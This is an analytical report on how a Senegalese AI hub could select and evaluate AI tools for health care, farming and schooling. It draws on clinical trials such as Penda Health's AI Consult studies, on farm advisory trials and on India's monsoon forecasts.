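The Nigerian hub is meant for mature tools, while the Senegalese hub, according to Ba, is meant to bring researchers, start-ups, companies and students together around locally designed tools. Under these plans, the two hubs would make quite different choices about whether to accept unfinished tools.

Mature tools are faster to scale because their developers have already worked through the early mistakes, so a hub with a three-year grant can have a working service before the money runs out. But few tools are mature, and choosing among them favours organisations that have already won large grants. Many of the tools come from other countries, where the clinics, languages and diseases may differ, so the evidence for them may not hold in Senegal. The country could also end up paying a foreign supplier for a service it cannot repair or change.

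Tools that Senegalese teams design from the start can fit local languages and habits better, and they keep the skills and income in the country. The risk is that they take too long to reach everyday use. If the hub began with five prototypes and they did only as well as the Ugandan projects, fewer than two would get past the pilot stage, and perhaps none within three years. Students and start-ups would still learn a great deal, which is worth funding, but patients in places like Kolda would benefit little.

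Adapting existing tools is a reasonable compromise. According to Camara, the World Bank update finds that the greatest benefits for the region lie in fitting AI to local data, languages and problems, and that building the most advanced models remains marginal there. A Senegalese company could take a tool that has worked elsewhere and rebuild the parts that users deal with directly, such as the language, the medical guidelines and the link to the patient record. The hub could spend most of its money on this and keep a small, separate budget for prototypes.

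### The candidates in Senegal

No public record shows that the hub has chosen any of the tools below. They are included because a selection team in Dakar would probably come across them.

| Tool | Purpose | Known funding | Users and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sura, by Kera Health Platforms | Processing health insurance claims | IFC investment of up to about $10 million | Tens of thousands of people covered, by the founder's count |
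| Kiriku Challenge prototypes | Voice services in Wolof, Pulaar and Serer | About $3,500 in prizes, plus one to two months of support | No regular users known |
| My Daily Health, by Kajou Senegal | Health information by chatbot, also offline | Gates Foundation grant | Test planned with 1,000 memory cards, no results known |
| AWA, by Andakia | Wolof-speaking assistant | None known | None known |
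| AI support for bilingual schooling | Helping a school reform to expand | None known | None known for the AI itself |

The Kiriku Challenge gives the best picture of what local start-ups can offer now. AI Hub Senegal, an older organisation separate from the Scaling Hub, ran it with the citizens' information platform Vie Publique Sénégal, as part of a programme with the digital ministry and the French embassy. allAfrica's *Kiriku Voice Challenge* (2026) reports that the organisers received 74 applications, chose 15 teams and narrowed them to ten finalists. The teams presented their work on 16 October 2026, less than two weeks before the hub's launch.

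Each team had a short time to find a concrete problem and build a prototype using open voice models that the programme had already produced. The prototypes include tools that explain school subjects and give people health information in their own languages. This approach starts from the technology, which is a sensible way to get a new resource into use, but a hub should start from the problem when choosing tools. The organisers seem aware of the limits. According to allAfrica's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), Daouda Tandiang Djiba, the chairman of AI Hub Senegal, asked companies and public bodies to help test the prototypes in real conditions and said that a shortage of computing power was holding developers back.

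Dakaractu's *IA et langues nationales* reports that the digital minister's representative wants the prototypes to become lasting services. The support is small for that ambition. The prizes total a little over two million francs, or about $1,200 for each of the three winners if they share the money equally. After one or two months of mentoring, a team will still have no clinic, no public owner and no budget. The hub might help these teams most this year by publishing its entry requirements, so that they know what to build towards.

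The remaining candidates are harder to judge. AWA, a general assistant, is for people like Binta, whom TRT Afrika interviewed for its article *AWA*. She cannot read or write and has to travel to get help with online services. The problem is large, since the article puts Senegal's literacy rate at about 42%, but it is not obvious which part of government would own a general assistant.

IDinsight's *AI-driven support for bilingual education in Senegal* describes a reform in which children learn to read in both French and a national language. The education ministry is piloting the reform in 12 of the country's 14 regions and needs teaching materials in several languages, so it could own an AI tool and would have a specific use for it. The drawback is that education is not among the sectors named for the Senegalese hub.

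### A worked example: Kera's claims service

Kera Health Platforms has more funding than the other candidates, and its product has been in use longer than most of theirs. Moustapha Cissé, who set up and ran Google's AI research centre in Ghana, founded the company in 2023 with Papa Sow, a former telecoms executive, and Hosam Mattar, a former medical director at the insurer AXA. Its platform is meant to connect medical records, laboratory results, prescriptions and insurance data. In September 2024 the company launched Sura, a service that uses AI to process health insurance claims, mostly over WhatsApp.

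Sura addresses a specific enough problem. Clinics in Senegal sometimes wait months for insurers to pay them, Cissé says in Leral.net's *Moustapha Cissé* (2026), a profile compiled from other news reports. A selection team would still need to know why the insurers pay late. Sura could help if staff check each claim by hand, but if insurers are short of cash, claims that are checked faster would still wait for payment. The benefit also goes first to people with insurance, whom the IFC (2023), the World Bank Group's investor in private companies, describes as a small minority across Africa.

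AI may be useful for checking claims, since they can come with prescriptions and receipts in many formats. But the state's digital patient record already logs millions of billed services. If clinics could send those entries straight to the insurer, fixed rules might check most of them, and AI would be needed only for unusual cases. The team could find out with a small test, running a few hundred old claims through both methods.

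Sura rates well as a finished product. In September 2023 the IFC (2023) was still helping Kera find out whether its planned records product was feasible and whether customers wanted it. Three years later Sura has customers and, according to Leral.net, has expanded to Côte d'Ivoire. Kera says that a person reviews the claims the AI flags and that the software never rejects a claim on its own. That protects patients and clinics from wrongful refusals. It does less to protect the insurer when the software fails to flag a false claim, so the team should ask how often the software flags valid claims and how often it misses false ones.

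The evidence for Sura is weak. AIMS Senegal (2026) writes that it cuts approval times from 120 days to 30 seconds. Cissé's own claim is more modest. According to Leral.net, he says the software can analyse some claims in about 30 seconds, while clinics sometimes wait months for payment. Faster analysis does not necessarily mean faster payment, which is what matters to clinics. AIMS is also not a neutral source, because it hosts the master's programme that Cissé founded. His figure of several tens of thousands of people covered has not been independently checked. Leral.net's editors want further evidence, including actual payment times and the opinions of insurers and clinics.

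The IFC's decision to invest in KERA does not fill this gap, because it is a judgement about the company's prospects, and a company can grow without making patients healthier. TechMoran's *IFC Eyes $10M Investment in Senegalese AI Health Startup KERA* (2025) described the investment as a proposal in early June 2025. The IFC approved up to about $10 million that month, according to allAfrica's *Moustapha Cissé dans le classement TIME des 100 personnalités les plus influentes* (2026).

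No public body is known to have agreed to own the service. The natural owner would be the agency that runs the state's health coverage schemes, working with the health ministry on the link to the patient record. Cissé also has a conflict of interest, because he sits on the National Digital Council, which advises the government. That should not rule Kera out, since a small country has few AI experts of Cissé's standing, but he should have no part in the decision.

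Kera's price per claim is not public. If it were 50 francs, a figure chosen only for illustration, processing one claim for every billed service in the patient record would cost about 142 million francs, or $250,000. That could be worth the money if faster payment kept clinics open and stocked, but not if clinics were paid no sooner than before.

The hub should not adopt or reject Sura on the current evidence. Kera may not need a grant, because the IFC's investment could be as large as Senegal's entire agreement with the Gates Foundation. But it lacks an independent test of Sura, which the hub could arrange with one insurer over six months. Some clinics would submit their claims through Sura while others kept their current process, and the insurer would record how many days it took for each clinic to be paid.

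## Testing health tools on real patients

An insurer can find out within six months whether a claims service such as Sura gets clinics paid sooner, because every payment has a date. Medical advice is harder to test because most primary care patients recover whatever the nurse does, a few get worse despite good care, and nobody can see how the same patient would have done without the software. A bad test can also hurt someone, so researchers usually begin with tests that carry no risk to patients and let a tool influence treatment only after it has passed them.

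### Five stages of testing

The cheapest way to test a health model is to put medical questions to it and to local clinicians, then have experts score both sets of answers. Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts and had a sample of 524 questions and answers scored. The team included staff from the centre that hosts the Rwandan hub. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a Kenyan study with similar results, reports that the five models tested in Rwanda beat local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale, and by somewhat less in Kinyarwanda.

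An exam can rule out a model that doesn't know enough medicine, but it's a poor test of how the model will work in a clinic. A written case contains the facts that matter, while a nurse has to get them from a feverish child and a worried parent. People who use a model also don't automatically gain its knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and doctors without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

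A trial in Pakistan had much better results, though like the other trial, it did not measure patients' health. The Lahore university LUMS reports that among 58 doctors, those with GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, against 43% for those with conventional resources. The Pakistani doctors without AI scored far lower than those in the other trial, so there was more room for AI to help.

The next stage is silent running. The software produces advice from real patients' information, but the people treating them never see it, and experts compare it with what a good clinician would have done. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for such a study in the Rwandan districts of Nyabihu and Musanze. Researchers would record consultations with community health workers, run a model on the transcripts and have an expert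 panel judge the results. Silent running can show how well a model handles incomplete and badly written information, but not whether a health worker would notice, believe or act on its advice.

A supervised trial in a few clinics can show which alerts health workers ignore and which of the AI's mistakes they copy. Health workers see the AI's advice while experienced doctors check the cases. Researchers can also plant mistakes in the advice. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a team in Pakistan gave some doctors flawed AI recommendations and others correct ones, after all of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI. A hub could copy the design cheaply, with written cases and a few dozen nurses.

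Supervised trials are too small to show whether patients do better with a tool. Researchers need a randomised trial, which randomly assigns care with the tool or usual care, so that a difference in patients' recovery can be credited to the tool. They often randomise health workers instead of patients, because a nurse who learns something from the software while treating one patient will remember it when treating the next, even if that patient is assigned to usual care.

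The last stage, monitoring, continues for as long as clinics use the tool. It can catch harms too rare for a trial to detect, and problems that appear after a supplier changes the model or a ministry changes its guidelines. But without a comparison group, a monitoring team that sees fewer errors can't easily tell whether the software or something else, such as a new manager, caused the drop.

### How AI Consult works

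AI Consult, the software that Penda Health uses in its Kenyan clinics, has been through more of these stages than most medical AI tools. Penda, a private company with a social mission, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and handles more than 1,000 visits a day. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. AI Consult is clinical decision support software, which advises a health worker during a consultation and leaves the decision to them.

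Penda's first attempt at decision support used no AI. In 2019 and 2020, it built decision trees for common conditions into its electronic patient record. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that within a year, staff followed the guidelines in over 90% of cases, up from a national baseline of 40%. Other quality work at the same time probably explains some of the rise. Penda moved on to a language model because the rules covered few conditions, but the result is a good reason to compare new AI tools with simple rules as well as with no tool. Rwanda already has experience with ePOCT+, a rule-based tool that could serve as such a comparison. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* reports on its trial among sick children there, in which clinics were not randomly assigned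 to use the tool.

The first version of AI Consult, from February 2024, gave advice when an officer clicked a button. Penda's quality team checked 100 of its answers and rated none unsafe. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review, in which a panel of trained physicians examined 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, but 115 answers (7.8%) contained a recommendation that could have harmed the patient, most often an unsuitable medicine.

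Chance can't explain the gap between the two reviews. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, fewer than one in 3,000 random samples of 100 answers would contain no harmful ones. The reviewers probably had different standards or looked at different kinds of cases. A hub should therefore write down what counts as harmful before reviewers start scoring.

The physicians also compared the advice with what the officers did next. Harmful advice appeared, wholly or partly, in the final notes of 67 of the 115 patients. The officers' first notes raised safety concerns far more often, in 37% of consultations, but the tool helped to remove the danger in only about a fifth of those. Officers were thus more likely to adopt a bad suggestion than to use a good one to correct their notes. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed by the advice.

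Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that it needs no button. An officer types into the patient record as usual. Each time the officer leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines), the system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, after removing the patient's identity. Standing instructions tell the model about Penda's clinics and Kenyan treatment guidelines, and include examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

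- Green means no concern, and the officer sees only a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger, and the officer has to acknowledge a pop-up before going on.

The officer can still keep the original plan after a red alert. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice is awkward to act on if it arrives after the officer has explained the treatment to the patient. The tool slowed down badly once many officers were using it at once, and engineers had to rework it until it returned answers in under three seconds on average. They also had to make it less strict, because early versions raised red alerts whenever the patient's history was incomplete, which happens in most busy clinics, and people stop reading alerts when they see too many.

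WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which an AI Consult alert worked. An officer named Njeri, presumably the one who spoke at the Goalkeepers event in Dakar, listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. She says she would have missed it on any other day and credits the tool. A specialist confirmed the defect and started treatment. The case shows how the tool can help, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

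### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. In the end, 57 officers had the tool and 49 did not. The software also ran silently for the officers without it, so the researchers could count the alerts those officers would have seen. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

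A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. From March on, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests.

Coaching and feedback also contributed to this result. During February, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could easily have been chance, and officers left many red alerts unresolved. Penda's managers then appointed an experienced user in each clinic to coach the others, and sent every officer a score comparing them with colleagues. By the end, about 20% of visits in the AI group finished with an unresolved red alert, compared with 40% in the other group. A ministry that buys the software without the coaching would probably get results closer to February's.

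Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. A difference this small could be due to chance, and fewer than four in ten patients answered. Patients' reports are also an uncertain guide to the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones, perhaps because they felt they had been treated properly.

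The study may overstate the improvement. OpenAI paid for it, and its employees helped to analyse and write it up. More importantly, the doctors on the panel never met the patients. They judged care from the notes, and the tool prompts officers to write fuller notes. By the end, the typical note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other, so some officers may have described their care better without giving better care. Consultations also became longer, with a median of 16 minutes against 13.

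One death during the study shows an ethical problem with running a tool silently. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw an officer who could not see AI Consult's output. The tool raised several red alerts about the heart and lungs, and the patient later died. Nobody knows whether seeing the alerts would have saved the patient. Any team that runs a tool silently should decide in advance whether a doctor will read the most serious alerts the same day, even though intervening makes the comparison harder to interpret.

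### The randomised trial

A second study, which measured patients' recovery, began four days after the first ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in the summer of 2026. They randomized 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The model was again GPT-4o. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the research.

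Researchers phoned the patients three and 14 days after their visits. Treatment counted as a failure if, for example, a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed emergency care or suffered harm from a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, judged whether treatment had failed in individual cases.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The estimate favors the tool while the raw numbers lean the other way because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the clinic in Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while in Pipeline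 the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at one clinic are sicker than at another, the raw comparison mixes that difference with the effect of the software.

The range includes no effect, so the trial did not show that AI Consult helps patients recover, but it does make a large benefit unlikely. In absolute terms, the range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The other results were mixed. Reviewers gave higher ratings to the notes and treatment plans of officers who had the tool, and those officers' patients spent slightly less on antibiotics. But the officers gave antibiotics to feverish patients about as often as colleagues without the tool did, and they were no better at finding high blood pressure or malnutrition. A panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of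 these cases and partly in 57%, and the panel thought most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

Supporters of the tool can fairly say that the trial was a hard test. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, which would be a large effect for any software. Penda's care was already better than average. Unlike in the first study, nobody pushed officers to use the tool. Some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult only weeks before and may have remembered what they learned.

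These points make a modest benefit quite possible but don't show there was one. Newer and much stronger models might do better, and the tool's design lets Penda swap models easily. But most red alerts were already good, and officers often did not follow them, so a better model would solve only part of the problem.

The result is even harder to apply to Senegal, because Penda's clinics are urban and private, and their officers type full notes during the visit. Senegal's national patient record mostly holds billing entries. Until staff there enter full notes during visits too, the hub would do better to spend money on the record than on a tool like AI Consult.

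### When better notes are not better care

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the weak point in the Penda research. In the study, 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano, northern Nigeria, saw 660 patients. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor then examined the patient from the beginning and provided the treatment, so neither the worker's plan nor the AI could do any harm. Afterwards, the doctor scored both versions of the plan without being told which one came after the AI's comments. Because of a labelling mistake early in the study, these scores cover only the later patients, about 450.

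The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients when they used the tool, and said in 95% of cases that it helped them give better care. The doctors, however, found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The share of plans that left out a necessary medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but useless tests rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. Laboratory results showed that, with the AI's comments, workers ordered fewer needless malaria tests but more needless tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and found no more people who were ill.

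Abaluck and colleagues also gave the notes of 59 patients to academic doctors who had not met them. These doctors judged that the AI had cut the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. The clinic doctors who had examined the same patients saw no clear change. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors had more training and may have better understood the long-term danger, while the clinic doctors had talked to the patients and may have doubted that they would keep up a more intensive treatment.

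A panel that reads notes can reach a different verdict from a doctor who has met the patient, whichever of them is right. Penda's error reductions of 13% and 16% are based on panels' readings of notes, so the real reductions were probably smaller. Penda's tool may still have reduced errors, because it differed from the one used in Kano. The Kano workers received comments once, after writing their plan, whereas Penda had spent months fitting its alerts to the way its officers work.

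The study also weakens the common safety argument that the AI's mistakes matter less because a person makes the final decision. The Kano workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations, but they were barely better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the doctor's. Together with the harmful advice that Penda's officers copied in 2024, this suggests that a health worker's approval is weak protection, at least when the worker has less training than the task requires.

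A chatbot for patients lacks even that protection. In UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji, who directs a centre for research on diagnosis in San Francisco, advises patients not to use public chatbots for a diagnosis or to decide how urgently they need care. He was commenting on research that included a 2026 randomised study of the general public. His advice may be too strict for a village where the alternative is no advice, but it does mean that a service like My Daily Health needs testing by real users who describe their own symptoms, as well as expert checks of its answers.

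### From relative falls to real numbers

How many errors a 16% fall represents depends on how common errors were to begin with. Korom and colleagues also report how many visits it takes to avoid one error. For diagnosis it takes 18.1, so the tool avoids about 55 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits (1,000 ÷ 18.1). If those 55 are 16% of the errors officers would make without the tool, that total is about 345 per 1,000 visits. The same calculation gives the other rows, with small differences from rounding.

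| Type of error | Without the tool, per 1,000 visits | With the tool | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 278 | 190 | 88 |
| Ordering tests | 349 | 313 | 36 |
| Diagnosis | 345 | 290 | 55 |
| Treatment | 568 | 496 | 72 |

At a clinic where only 50 visits in 1,000 involved a diagnostic error, the same 16% reduction would prevent eight errors. A hub should therefore ask suppliers how many errors their tool prevented per 1,000 visits, and what the starting error rate was at the clinics where they measured this.

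Avoiding errors also doesn't always prevent harm. The panel's scores imply 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits, while the later trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000, and there may have been no reduction. Many errors, such as prescribing a needless antibiotic for a cold, don't change how the patient feels two weeks later. Some still matter, because unnecessary antibiotics help bacteria become resistant, but a two-week trial won't detect that.

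Rare harms are much harder to measure. Suppose the tool's advice seriously injures one patient in 10,000. The trial's AI group had 4,693 patients, so researchers would expect about 0.5 injuries and have a 63% chance of seeing none. They would need about 30,000 patients in that group to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. Yet if a country's clinics used the tool in five million consultations a year, it would injure 500 people annually. The trial's finding of no serious harm from AI Consult is therefore reassuring about common harms but provides little evidence about rare ones.

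Comparing two groups takes even more patients, because some patients die or go to hospital without the tool too. About four patients in 1,000 in the trial's comparison group did so. By a standard formula, a trial would need roughly 55,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from four to three per 1,000. It would need more if it assigned officers, instead of individual patients, to the groups. Agweyu and colleagues report that they would have needed over 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in such rare events, and that they decided not to extend the trial.

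Few research teams can pay for a study of that size, but a hub might be able to use a national rollout instead. A national programme can't reach every clinic at once. If a lottery sets the order, the clinics still waiting become a fair comparison group, and the hub can compare hospital admissions and deaths using records that clinics already keep. The main extra cost is making sure those records are complete. The hub would also have to resist ministers and donors who want their favourite districts to go first.

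### The Gates Foundation and OpenAI programme

Such a lottery would suit Horizon 1000, the foundation's programme with OpenAI for 1,000 African clinics, starting in Rwanda. Its $50 million budget, also reported in allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026), averages $50,000 per clinic. That would pay for computers, an internet connection and training, but not many extra nurses.

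If each of the 1,000 clinics saw 20 patients a day on 250 days a year, they would handle five million visits a year, or 100,000 a week. In a few weeks, the programme could study the number of patients that the Penda researchers could not afford, if it keeps a comparison group and records what happens to people after they leave.

The partners announced Horizon 1000 some months before the results of the AI Consult trial appeared. The foundation had paid for that trial, and the researchers had submitted their paper by December 2025, so the foundation may well have known the outcome. Going ahead was defensible, since the trial found no sign of common harms and Penda's unusually good clinics had less room for improvement than most. But the expansion is based on better notes and fewer apparent errors, and on the hope that patients will benefit. The foundation's Mark Suzman told Bishop (2026), in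 *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, that efficiency gains from AI can't make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

Progress in Rwanda is hard to judge from outside. The allAfrica article *Bill Gates in Rwanda to Explore Health, AI Progress* (2026) reported that Gates visited in July 2026 to look at the country's work in health, AI and digital infrastructure, but it is unclear how many clinics were using the programme's tools by then. The number of clinics with the software installed would be a poor measure of progress anyway, because staff may not use it. In the third quarter of 2024, every Penda clinic had AI Consult, but officers used it in fewer than half of their consultations. Better measures would be the share of visits in which staff open the advice, how often they change a plan because of it, and how many patients return with the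 same complaint.

### Tools that read images

Software that reads medical images is easier to test than software that gives general advice, because there is usually a right answer to compare it with. Pregnancy ultrasound is a good example. Finding the right view of a baby and measuring it normally takes long training. With AI guidance, a midwife typically moves a handheld probe across the woman's abdomen in a set pattern, and the software picks out usable images and estimates the age of the pregnancy or the baby's position. A specialist can then scan the same woman to check the result.

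One such project is under way in Kenya through AMPATH, a partnership between Moi University, the public health system and foreign universities. The Gates Foundation's *How POCUS is changing pregnancy care in Kenya* stresses that getting a small device to a trained health worker takes a large partnership. ("POCUS" stands for point-of-care ultrasound, a scan done at the patient's side.) One of the Rwandan hub's five projects is similar. An accurate scan helps only if someone can act on it. Learning three weeks before the birth that a baby is lying feet first could save its life if the mother can reach a hospital with a surgeon, but otherwise does little except worry her. A trial should therefore count safe births as well as correct scans.

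Screening chest X-rays for tuberculosis raises a different problem, false alarms. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has accepted software in place of a human reader for screening people aged 15 and over. Its minimum target for a first screening test is to catch 90% of people with the disease and clear 70% of those without it. Suppose a team screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis. Software that just meets the target would find 90 of them and miss ten. It would also flag 2,970 people without the disease, so the laboratory would test 34 people for every case it confirmed. In a crowded prison where 500 out of 10,000 people had the disease, the same software would require about seven tests per confirmed case.

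Accuracy figures from another country are not enough to plan a screening programme in Senegal. The hub would also need to know how common tuberculosis is among the people it wants to screen, and how many tests the laboratories can handle. The software may also perform differently on images from older X-ray machines, or on lungs scarred by earlier infections. A Senegalese team could check this without putting patients at risk by running the software on several thousand stored X-rays from patients whose laboratory results it already has. The team could then set the alarm threshold before screening begins, so that the software doesn't flag more people than the laboratories can test.

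## Testing tools for farmers and schools

AI tools for farmers need the same general stages of testing as health tools, but each round takes much longer. A clinic sees new patients every day, and researchers can phone them two weeks later. A Senegalese farmer who plants in June on an AI tool's advice doesn't harvest until autumn, and a team that makes a mistake in its trial has to wait until the next June to try again.

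Even the harvest is weak evidence on its own of whether a tool works, because the weather usually affects it more than the advice does. India's monsoon rainfall was nearly 40% below normal by 17 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *India monsoon starts almost 40% short as El Nino curbs rain* (2026). If a team introduced a tool that month and compared the harvest with the previous year's, it would mostly be measuring the effect of the change in rainfall.

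Researchers therefore need a comparison group that farms through the same season without the tool. This group should cover many villages, because one flood can ruin the crops of a whole district. Assigning the tool to whole villages instead of single farmers also helps, because farmers talk to each other. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) reports that people in Pakistan whose neighbours received weather forecasts changed their own plans too.

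Good advice can also fail because the farmer has no way to follow it. A tool may correctly recommend a drought-tolerant seed that no local dealer stocks, or fertiliser that the farmer can't afford before the harvest. This is a serious limit in Senegal, where farmers irrigate less than 5% of the land and few can borrow, according to AICCRA's *Scaling climate-smart innovations in Senegal* (2025). (AICCRA is an African climate programme of CGIAR, an international network of farm research centres.)

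### What to count

Downloads, users and messages sent are the easiest numbers to collect, but they are nearly useless for judging a tool. In 2015, CCAFS's *The impact of climate information services in Senegal* described forecasts by radio and text message as "potentially reaching" 7.4 million rural people. That figure is closer to the number of people within range of a radio station than to the number who used a forecast.

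The share of farmers who follow the advice is a better measure. Yield and income are better still, but harder to measure. Suppose yields typically vary between farmers by half the average. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 2,500 farmers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4% rise in yield, and about 10,000 to detect a 2% rise. It would need even more if whole villages, rather than individual farmers, were assigned to each group. Income varies even more than yield, because it also depends on prices and costs.

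For weather forecasts, there is a good argument for measuring farmers' decisions instead of their yields. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, give the example of a farmer who hears that a dry spell is likely and buys drought-tolerant seed, which yields less in a normal year. If the rain comes after all, the farmer harvests less than the neighbours, but the choice was still sensible, just as insurance can be worth buying in a year without a fire. One season's yields therefore can't show whether the forecast helped. Farmers who understand an accurate forecast and change their plans because of it probably expect to be better off, and they know their own farms better than researchers do.

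This argument doesn't apply to chatbots, whose accuracy is often unknown. The health workers in Kano changed their prescriptions for over half of their patients after reading an AI's comments, but care hardly improved. Once someone has separately checked a forecast's accuracy, a hub could judge the forecast by whether farmers change their decisions, but when testing a chatbot the hub should also measure yields.

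### Advice by phone

The best large trial of phone advice tested Ama Krushi, a service in the Indian state of Odisha that has no AI chatbot. It sends farmers recorded messages every week and lets them phone in questions, which agronomists answer within a few days. For *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025), Cole, Goldberg and colleagues recruited 13,675 rice farmers and randomly offered half of them the service.

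In the first season, farmers with the service answered 55% of the calls and listened to about half of each call they answered, so they heard less than 30% of the advice. Surveys of the 5,204 farmers who joined first still showed a 1.74% rise in yield and a 4.12% rise in total harvest. At Odisha's average yield, the rise in yield is about 41 kilograms of rice per hectare.

The benefit seemed to depend on the weather. Harvests rose by 9% in areas with too much rain, and severe crop losses fell by 21% in areas with too little, but the service made almost no difference where rivers flooded early in the season. Satellite estimates of yield, which covered all the farmers, showed a gain in the first year and none in the second. Cole and colleagues suspect that farmers had changed how much of their land they planted, which the estimates didn't account for. They also estimate that measuring profits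 precisely would have required roughly ten times as many farmers.

A gain of 2% to 4% is small but can easily be worth having, because the service is cheap. The Innovation Commission reports that the annual cost per farmer fell below $0.20 as the service grew to five million people. Two of the four researchers work for Precision Development, the non-profit that built the service, and the Gates Foundation helped fund the study, so an independent repeat would be useful.

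AI chatbots could improve farming advice by answering at once and asking about the farmer's own field, but so far there is little evidence that they do. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes five prototypes funded by the Gates Foundation for Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. A study of 800 farmers measured how satisfied they were, and the teams struggled with slow answers and local languages. Digital Green, a non-profit, reports more than a million users of its FarmerChat assistant in *Cultivating the Future* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure whether their crops improved.

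The World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?* credits a tool called Virtual Agronomist with "profit gains up to 4.7 times" and yield increases of 1.6 times, but does not describe a comparison group. "Up to" refers to the most successful users, who might have done well anyway. Randomised trials of phone advice find gains of a few per cent, so claims this large should be tested in a trial before anyone spends money because of them.

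Trials now under way should provide better evidence. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, a trial of FarmerChat in 600 Kenyan villages, follows farmers' practices, yields and income over two seasons and is due to end in March 2027. A similar trial, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026), covers 317 villages and runs until January 2028. In northern Nigeria, *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* tests fertiliser advice in 240 villages, but every farmer in the study can use the AI tool, so the trial seems better suited to comparing kinds of advice than to testing whether AI advice is better than none. The Senegalese hub could reasonably wait for the Kenyan results before paying for a farm chatbot on a large scale.

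### India's monsoon forecasts

The largest use of AI for farmers so far is a weather forecast. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly text messages forecasting when the monsoon would reach their area. The date matters because seed can die if a farmer plants after the first showers and a dry spell follows, and planting late shortens the growing season.

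Researchers began by testing existing models on past seasons. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes how they compared six global AI weather models' predictions of the date when continuous rain starts in each area. Two did well enough to use, one from Google and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

The next step was to work out what farmers already know. A simple forecast gives the historical chance of rain starting in a given week, but a farmer still waiting in late June knows that the rain must be getting closer. Aitken and colleagues give an example from southern India. If the rains haven't started by 26 June, the chance that they will start in the next week is 9% based on the historical average, but 42% in a model that accounts for the wait.

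For forecasts more than a week ahead, the AI models alone weren't reliably better than this improved guess, so the researchers combined the two AI forecasts with the guess, giving each more weight at the times when it had been most accurate. Farmers received the result as probabilities for the coming weeks, so that a cautious farmer could wait while a neighbour with a second income took the risk. A hub could test any forecasting tool the same way, by asking the supplier to show that its forecasts are better than what farmers already know, instead of comparing them with an old average.

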